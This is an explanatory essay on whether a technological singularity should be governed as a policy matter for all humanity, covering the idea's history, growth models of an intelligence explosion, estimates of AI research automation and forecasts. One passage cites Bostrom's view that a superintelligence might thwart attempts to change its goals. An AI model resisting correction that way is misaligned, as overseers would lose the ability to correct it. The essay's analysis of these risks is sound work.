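# Whether a Technological Singularity Should Be Treated as a Policy Matter for All of Humanity

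## What a technological singularity is, and the argument for a common response

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology, driven by machine intelligence, advances so fast that human life changes radically and forecasts fail. Most accounts start from superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work. Such AI would be better than people at designing AI, so progress would no longer depend on how fast people can think. The idea developed in the 1950s and 1960s and spread through science fiction and popular books long before many academics took it up.

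Some writers argue that a technological singularity would affect every human being, so people should start now to agree on ethical principles for it and govern it together. Others reply that the event is too speculative to plan for, that planning for it distracts from present problems or does harm, or that policy for gradual change is enough. The disagreement is partly about terms, since people use "singularity" for several different things, and "a policy matter" can mean anything from paying a few researchers to watch for it to signing a treaty with inspectors and penalties.

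### From Good to Chalmers

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word to history. In 1958 his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology that appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind rather than superhuman intellect.

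The mechanism came from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In a passage quoted by later writers, including the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) in *The Singularity*, Good imagines a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's opening sentence states that the survival of man depends on building the machine early, so the paper is not simply a warning.

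In a 1959 paper, excerpted in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good already expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, leading to either utopia or the extermination of the human race. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science. He guessed it would happen in 1978.

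Vinge shifted the emphasis from the machines to the people trying to foresee them. In a 1983 magazine piece, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes at length, he compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole and said that it made realistic fiction about an interstellar future impossible. His 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each trial has to happen in the real world, while people run trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran trials faster still would, he argued, open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He listed four routes to such minds: computers, large networks that "wake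 up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. By his reckoning, the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade, so the whole twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the speed of the year 2000, and the twenty-first will bring about twenty thousand years of progress at that speed. He expects people to merge with their machines, whereas Vinge feared that machines might displace them. Kurzweil also distinguishes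 the singularity from the day a computer first matches a human. According to AI Impacts, a research project that has summarised his forecasts, he excludes the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he kept to a date of around 2045.

Chalmers thought academics had been wrong to ignore the singularity, and he set out Good's reasoning as a formal argument so that critics could see which step they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades,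 which is slower than most believers in a singularity expected. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

Each step of Chalmers's argument is also qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. War or a shortage of resources could be a defeater. So could a lack of desire to continue, or active prevention by legal, financial or military means, and Chalmers thought these motivational defeaters were the most likely. The argument therefore already allows for policy to affect whether a singularity happens, since a government that successfully bans the research is a defeater.

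### Three meanings of one word

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people blend three distinct ideas into "Singularity paste". He found a core claim and a much stronger one in each idea.

Accelerating change is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves that let forecasters predict dates fairly precisely. Kurzweil uses "singularity" in this sense. He insists that growth rates stay finite and that the word is a metaphor for how hard the shift is to comprehend with present-day intelligence.

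Vinge instead used "Singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can know what such a mind would do without being at least as intelligent, so everything after its arrival would be unpredictable. Superhuman intelligence creates this horizon, and Vinge called it the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

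Good did not use the word "singularity", but he described an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems improve AI and compress years of advances into months or less. Chalmers adopts this as the core sense. He distinguishes it from a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. The strict sense comes from a simple calculation. If machines take two years to double their own speed, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so the total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, stays under four years however many doublings occur. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but he thinks the process might still go far beyond human capacity before it reached a limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced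 Artificial Intelligence*, uses "singularity hypothesis" more narrowly, for the possibility that superintelligence emerges suddenly, perhaps within days of roughly human-level AI.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099 is predicting a world that, under the strong horizon claim, nobody can predict. They also assume that progress will continue at its present pace, which would not hold in an intelligence explosion.

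These differences affect how a government could prepare. Accelerating change would give it a trend to track and some years of warning. An intelligence explosion might give it very little warning, so it would have to act beforehand. If the singularity is a true horizon, it is unclear how anyone could plan for what lies past it.

Still, a government can ask whether it should be ready for a change of that size without knowing which of these is coming. The broader term "singularity-type event" therefore covers any AI-driven change of comparable speed and worldwide scale, whether or not growth follows the mathematics of a true singularity. It includes any intelligence explosion that reaches that speed and scale. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions in which AI improves only software, software and chip design, or software, chip design and chip production,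 and all three types can qualify. The term also includes a rapid worldwide upheaval caused by AI systems that never become superintelligent. It excludes the collapse of a single industry, however fast. Transpolitica mentions that Singularity University, which teaches courses on exponential technology, uses "singularity" for disruptions such as digital photography's victory over film, but these are too small to count here. Vinge's biological route is also excluded unless AI drives it.

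### What makes an event policy-relevant

A possible event is policy-relevant for a government or other body when taking it into account changes what that body should do now. Size or certainty alone is not enough, because even a huge or certain event may leave that body with nothing to do about it.

The body can apply the definition as a test by ranking the options open to it today, including doing nothing, first as though the event could not happen and then taking the possibility into account. If the same option ranks best both times, the event is not policy-relevant for that body.

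Suppose astronomers find a comet that may hit the Earth in ten years. If a space agency ignores the comet, its best option is to continue its existing programme. If it takes the comet into account, its best option is to track the orbit closely and start work on a way to deflect it, because that work takes years. The comet is policy-relevant because considering it changes the best option. This would be true even if a hit were far from certain, as long as the damage would be very great and the first steps fairly cheap.

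If the same comet were instead certain to hit a million years from now, the harm would be no smaller. But today's agency could leave the whole job to later generations with better tools and lose nothing by waiting, so its best option would not change. Distance in time matters only because it usually means that nothing is lost by waiting. If only a nudge given this decade could turn the comet aside, it would be policy-relevant today, even with the collision a million years away.

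The last case is a disaster nobody could influence, such as a burst of radiation from space that will kill everyone next year and against which no shelter would help. Although it is near, certain and total, it fails the test. A government might still have a duty to tell its people the truth, or to stop making them save for retirement. The disaster would then change what the government should do, and would be policy-relevant to that small extent. It fails the test completely only if nobody can influence either the event or how people live through it.

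Under this definition, whether an event is relevant to a body depends on the options that body has. A country with rockets could respond to the ten-year comet in ways that a country without them could not. The second country may only be able to build shelters and press its allies to act. The event can also be good. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and a government could have reason to act now to make such benefits more likely or to spread them further. Applying the test requires only enough information to show that the ranking changes, not an exact date or probability.

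### The argument in five premises

The case for a common response to a singularity-type event runs as follows.

1. Possibility: there is a real chance of the event within the reach of present policy.
2. Scope: the event would affect everyone.
3. Claim: those who bring the event about or govern it owe everyone it would affect consideration and a say.
4. Actionability: steps taken beforehand would improve the outcome.
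5. Coordination: some of those steps need agreement across borders.

The argument requires only that a singularity be possible, which is easier to show than that one will happen. Good wrote in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon made the subject worth raising, because the repercussions would be so enormous. Bostrom and Chalmers both argue the same way. The phrase "within the reach of present policy" excludes events as remote as a comet strike a million years away. Laws, institutions and research programmes begun today may shape events for some decades, but their influence after that is much less certain.

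In Scope, "everyone" means every living person, whether helped or harmed, and some could fare better than others. An event that made some countries rich and others destitute would satisfy Scope, and so would one that killed everybody, which Vinge considered possible.

The claim is that everyone's interests should be considered and that everyone should have a say, and a writer can hold one part without the other. Bostrom argues for consideration. He holds that at least all humans should get a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide, and he warns against builders who would make it serve only themselves or their sponsors. A generous laboratory could in principle meet that demand without asking anyone. Having a say would give people influence over the decision, not only a share in the result. Good came close to arguing for this in 1962, when he proposed that there should eventually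 be only one of these machines, "under the control of the United Nations". But his stated reason was to keep rival machines from coming into conflict, and he did not argue that the world's people had a right to be heard.

On Actionability, Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible at all, but that early action might still matter. He wrote that people start the process and so have some freedom to set its initial conditions, as a small thing can set off an avalanche. He added that it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. Bostrom considers the decisive initial condition to be the top-level goal that designers give the first superintelligence, because the superintelligence might later be able to thwart any attempt to change course. In 1970, Good wanted a more modest step, an association to study the matter, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed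 the implications and safeguards by 1980.

Chalmers gives the standard reason for Coordination in a footnote. He had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of human-level or superhuman AI because of the risks. They generally agreed that it would not, because holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. If they are right, a state will not hold back alone, though several might do so together. Vinge had made the same observation about competition but was more pessimistic. He thought progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and feared it.

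### Three conclusions of rising strength

People who accept some or all of these premises can reach quite different conclusions. The mildest is attention, which means that governments and other bodies should study the possibility of a singularity and monitor for signs of it. Preparation goes further and means acting in advance at home, for example by training officials or setting safety rules for domestic companies. Binding collective control means enforceable rules across borders. These three conclusions depend on different premises, and some of the premises they share must hold more strongly for one conclusion than for another.

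| Premise | Attention | Preparation | Binding collective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Scope | For the body's own people | For the body's own people | For everyone |
| Claim | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for a say beyond the leading states |
| Actionability | Study could improve a later decision | Acting now beats waiting | Acting now beats waiting |
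| Coordination | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, and voluntary promises must be insufficient |

Attention still requires a little Actionability. If nothing anyone learned could change a decision, as with the burst of radiation, monitoring would only satisfy curiosity. But the threshold is low, and attention is the conclusion that the "even a small chance" reasoning in Good, Bostrom and Chalmers most directly supports.

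A government that prepares must also believe that certain steps are worth taking now and would be worse or impossible later. It could sensibly prepare for an event that affected only its own citizens, because of its ordinary duty to them, so the case for preparing does not depend on worldwide Scope or the universal Claim.

The argument needs the premises Claim and Scope only if the rules are supposed to bind everybody. Two rival powers could sign an enforceable treaty out of mutual fear and owe nothing to anyone else, and Possibility, Actionability and Coordination would be enough to support that. But those three premises don't explain why a country with no AI industry should have any part in writing the rules. Claim is meant to give that reason, and Scope is meant to extend it to every country. Without them, the argument supports only a bargain among the leading states, which may be worth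 having but is not a policy for all of humanity.

Coordination alone also does not justify binding control. Even if some steps need agreement, the agreement may not need enforcement, since states sometimes keep promises that nobody can compel them to keep. An advocate of binding control has to add that voluntary promises would fail in this case, and that somebody could detect and deter cheating. Someone who doubts either addition can still accept the conclusions about attention and preparation, but someone who rejects Possibility has to give up all three conclusions.

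## Whether it could happen

The premise of Possibility requires some way for a singularity-type event to come about. The one researchers have studied most is the loop Good described, in which AI improves AI. At a present-day AI company, this would roughly start with staff giving AI systems research tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and checking results. Some of that work produces a better system, which either does things the old one could not or does the same things with less computing power. The company then uses the new system for research. The new system can take on more of the tasks, and the same chips may run more copies of it, so the company has a larger and more capable research workforce, and the next improvement may come sooner.

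Older technologies also helped improve themselves. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI may differ because it could take over a growing share of the work that produces its successors. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper with, among others, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies automating that work. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put improved software to use almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

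Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and models have used about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for error, they put the number between 2 million and 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems.

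Numbers alone do not guarantee acceleration. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, even a fast-growing workforce will fall behind.

### Three kinds of growth

The usual way to model the loop is an equation in which the speed of progress depends on how good AI already is:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the ability of AI systems on some numerical scale, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly existing ability feeds into further progress. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) starts from this equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

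When r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed of progress. Ability may keep rising forever, but the percentage gain shrinks each year. When r is exactly 1, the percentage gain stays the same, which is exponential growth. When r is above 1, the percentage gain keeps rising and A reaches infinity on a definite date. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. After one year, A is 2.25 if r is ½ and about 2.72 if r is 1. If r is 2, A reaches 10 after 0.9 of a year, 100 after 0.99, and infinity at the end of the year.

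Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to become infinitely capable. Because the equation reaches an infinite value at a particular date, it must stop fitting before then, though it may fit well for much of the time leading up to it.

### The time each cycle takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, but companies improve AI in steps. They design a system, train it, test it and only then use it to develop the next one. Ord's main result, from August 2026, concerns the length of this cycle, which he calls the generation time.

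If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can fit before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite however large the gains are. Ord proves that a true singularity occurs if and only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains add up without limit. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on shrink fast enough because they add up to 2, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly because their sum grows without limit.

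Whether a singularity occurs depends surprisingly little on the size of each gain in ability. In one of Ord's examples, each cycle multiplies ability by an enormous and growing factor, but no singularity occurs because the nth cycle takes 1/n units of time. In another, the gains shrink as 1/n, but a singularity occurs because the cycles shorten slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

Ord illustrates the result with a simplified case that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the digital researchers working on the next doubling. The doublings therefore take 2 years, 1 year, ½ a year and so on. These times add up to 4 years, so speed becomes infinite at year 4. Chalmers's strict sense of "singularity" rests on the same sum.

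Now suppose that no doubling can take less than half a year, perhaps because chips still take time to make. The table compares computing speed, as a multiple of its starting value, with this floor, without it, and under a steady trend of two years per doubling.

| Years from the start | No floor | Floor of half a year | Steady two years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
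| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | Infinite | 16 | 4 |
| 5.5 | – | 128 | 6.7 |
| 10 | – | 65,536 | 32 |

With the floor, growth stays finite, but by year 5.5 it has reached 128-fold, against about 7-fold on the steady trend. A government that had planned for 7-fold would be badly unprepared. Proving that a mathematical singularity is impossible would therefore not settle whether governments should prepare. Ord makes a similar point with a milder case. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

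He thinks there is likely a minimum time needed to develop each generation of AI. If so, AI's ability would first grow exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI took over the work, each generation would take less time and the growth rate would rise. Once that time reached its minimum, ability would grow exponentially at a much faster rate, and later level off as AI neared some limit.

His result also limits what monitoring can show. Suppose ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the simple equation, this would look like r above 1 and an approaching singularity. But if the pattern continued, ability would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is very fast but never infinite. Whether a process explodes depends on its whole future course, so a few months of figures are only limited evidence either way.

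### Estimates of the returns to research

Chan and colleagues use past AI research to estimate how strong the loop would be. They write progress as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. A larger λ means that extra labour speeds up progress more, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI systems do all the research and their effective number rises in proportion to A, a multiple of A can stand in for E. The speed of progress is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β).

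Ord starts from this equation and uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Both quantities equal 1 when λ equals β, so both definitions give the same threshold for acceleration, but their values can differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.25 and Chan's is 1.5, so putting Chan's ratio into Ord's equation would give the wrong growth path.

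The figures come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of λ/β lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Because β is so close to 1, both definitions of r give about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. Tenfold acceleration needs about eight and a half doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. Those nine take about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

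The calculation starts from the day AI can do all of AI research, which has not arrived. It also assumes that the ratio stays constant and that nothing else limits progress, such as a shortage of computing power or data. The ratio is very uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The estimate may be too high because companies were also rapidly adding computing power during past software gains, and this may have caused some of the progress attributed to software. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, which would make the estimate too low.

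The average λ looks high too. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, although people working in parallel tend to duplicate one another's efforts. Ord's account of the model caps λ at 1 for this reason. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so this doubt alone would not change the result much.

Ord's point about cycles raises a bigger problem. By the ninth doubling, software quality would be doubling in about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. The company would have to get several doublings out of each training run or find most of its improvements without retraining. If the series continued, software quality would become infinite about 19 months from the start, so the equation is already close to breaking down when it yields the tenfold figure. The estimate is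 more useful as evidence that a large acceleration could fit into a couple of years than as a forecast of how it would unfold.

### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt the strong claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Most of the measurements now available came after he wrote, so they provide a test of his reasons.

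One reason to doubt that a singularity will happen is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that handing the work to AI would not help, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. Even a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement would become very large over many rounds.

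The best reply is that the models already account for ideas getting harder to find, through β. Progress can still accelerate if the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. Whether it would has to be measured, and the measurements are close to that threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of computing power supports. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, the same computing power has to be spread over more tasks.

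Both kinds of progress must therefore be fast enough, and Tadepalli expresses each as a return that must exceed 1. He estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, a software-driven explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. The result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

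Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. This is a good argument against an unlimited explosion, but Chan and colleagues are worried about just such a tenfold speed-up. The fraction that is hard to automate may also shrink, and Tadepalli attempts to measure how quickly with a capability estimate. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

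Computing power is the bottleneck that researchers have examined most directly. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use a lot of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The estimate is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024 as wages and chip prices moved. If the elasticity is above 1, a lab can largely make up for scarce computing power with more thinking, but if it is below 1, extra thinking eventually achieves very little without more computing power.

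Whitfill and Wu's two models lead to opposite conclusions. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible. They then counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Such experiments get more expensive as models grow. The elasticity was now around zero, meaning that extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then be possible only if better software made ideas so much easier to find that human researchers could set one off unaided, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible.

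They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every lab in every year spent a third as much computing power on research as on training, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. The result leaves the question open. Much depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a very large model. Some can, and AI researchers might find ways to learn more from them, but Chan and colleagues say that settling the matter will take more data. Tadepalli's model leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, so his 49% would be too high if those limits are strict.

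Data could also run short, since text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies get round this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. Much of AI research can be checked this quickly, but biologists often have to wait for results from the physical world. An intelligence explosion might therefore improve AI far more in some fields than in others.

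### Physical limits and the meaning of growth

Thorstad also argues that growth in nature runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together makes chips overheat, and each new factory costs billions of dollars. He compares AI with world population, which grew so fast in the mid-twentieth century that a 1960 paper projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

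Nobody in this debate denies that a ceiling exists. Chan and colleagues say that the returns to research must eventually drop below 1, and Ord lists several places where AI might stall, from the limits of silicon chips to the limits of intelligence itself. Policy depends on how far away the ceiling is. The end of one hardware trend does not settle that question, because software can improve a good deal without smaller transistors. The population example can also support preparing for growth that will eventually stop. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a government that ignored this growth because it would one day stop would have planned for far too few schools.

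Thorstad's remaining objection to the growth claims is that large increases in computing power produce only modest increases in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has consistently grown exponentially.

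Ord replies that whether progress is linear or exponential often depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithms of a player's strength. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

There is also now a candidate for the measure Thorstad asked for, the "time horizon" estimated by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli reports that it has doubled every four to seven months for software and research tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024.

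These figures weaken Thorstad's claim that no such measure exists, but they do not refute the argument behind it. Computing power was growing very quickly at the same time, so the gains may still be small relative to the inputs. Ord also warns that a time horizon behaves like the average time between failures. It could become infinite for a system that is perfectly reliable at a narrow range of tasks but still lacks other human abilities.

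### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad argues that two of the best-known philosophical defences fail to overcome these doubts. Chalmers's argument relies on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was not very different in intelligence from an average human, who designed nothing of importance, yet he designed a computer. Thorstad objects that this single observation comes from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and cannot show that the relationship would hold through many later rounds of improvement. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

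Both criticisms seem right, but the argument no longer has to depend on Turing. Economists can now ask how much a better AI model adds to the productivity of AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate with no additional staff or computing power. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) appeared. On these figures, the feedback loop does not yet sustain itself. But the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will pass 15% soon. Thorstad's point that local evidence cannot prove sustained growth still stands, and Ord reaches much the same conclusion from the mathematics.

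In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the rate of AI progress as "optimization power", the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving AI, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further improvement takes. An intelligence explosion requires high optimization power and low recalcitrance for a sustained period. Thorstad argues that Bostrom bases some of his reasons for expecting this on plausible improvements, such as faster hardware or larger training sets, without showing that they would be large or sustained enough. In other cases, such as the idea that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, Thorstad argues that Bostrom restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

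Bostrom's most dramatic growth curve also depends on recalcitrance falling as AI improves. To make this plausible, he supposed that AI might double in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, in line with the history of chips and software. Thorstad replies that the effort behind better chips rose eighteen-fold, and that AI did not become more intelligent at the same rate as chips improved. Thorstad's argument is stronger, but the newer models do not depend on Bostrom's reading of history. They allow each further percentage gain to require more effort than the last, and are used to examine whether automated researchers could supply that effort.

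### What companies report about automation

AI companies have begun to publish figures on AI R&D automation, the share of AI research and development that AI systems do. According to figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of this work at Anthropic with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. AI systems' share of approved code had risen from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found one of the company's models able to work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

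In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every human working day. A person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

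OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), an update published in November, estimates that agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing code to run finished models. Some of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

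People still supply most of the central ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind the September model GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. The researchers responsible for later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of their core ideas.

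It is hard to say how much faster progress is as a result, partly because staff may misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the report's survey of staff provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small. METR also thought the report had missed the possibility of a large acceleration before research was fully automated. So a company cannot rule one out just by showing that people still do some of the work.

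Even if productivity were measured accurately, it would be uncertain how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take a boost roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, and guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. A fourfold gain, if real, would be nearly enough to double progress by Redwood's estimate but far too small by Anthropic's.

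The results so far show steady progress rather than an explosion. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, cites OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points a year for the best models' progress on Epoch's index since August 2025. Epoch's figure, measured since late 2024, is 14. Over part of that period, agent time per OpenAI researcher grew about elevenfold. This large increase in machine labour coincided with only a modest change in the trend, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ and work done by agents this autumn may not show up until later models.

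Higher scores may also overstate how useful AI is outside research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026, Epoch staff gave six models real tasks from their own jobs. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the staff would expect of an employee. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding better training methods, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Narrow abilities could improve quickly while broad ones improved slowly. Slow adoption is also central to the view of AI as a normal technology. An intelligence explosion confined to AI research would not be a singularity-type event until its effects spread.

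### The record of forecasts

Good's guess of 1978 was far too early, and later forecasts have varied widely. Thorstad cites surveys from about ten years ago in which the median AI researcher gave human-level AI a 50% chance by around 2050. Whitfill and Wu mention two influential essays by former OpenAI researchers that forecast much faster progress. *AI-2027* projects superintelligence by 2027, and *Situational Awareness* by the end of the decade.

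Chan and colleagues offer a narrower and more tentative forecast. They estimate that METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI systems could complete research projects that take a person several months. The date would be later at the slower rates Tadepalli reports. None of these dates has arrived, so no one can yet tell which forecasters were right.

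Extending a trend also requires judging whether it is speeding up, which can be hard. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year all along and was becoming a larger part of the total.

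### How much evidence the premise needs

Thorstad's most general reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He says it is not enough to show that very fast growth is physically possible or that a few considerations point towards it. He argues that people should give the singularity hypothesis a low probability until its defenders produce much more evidence.

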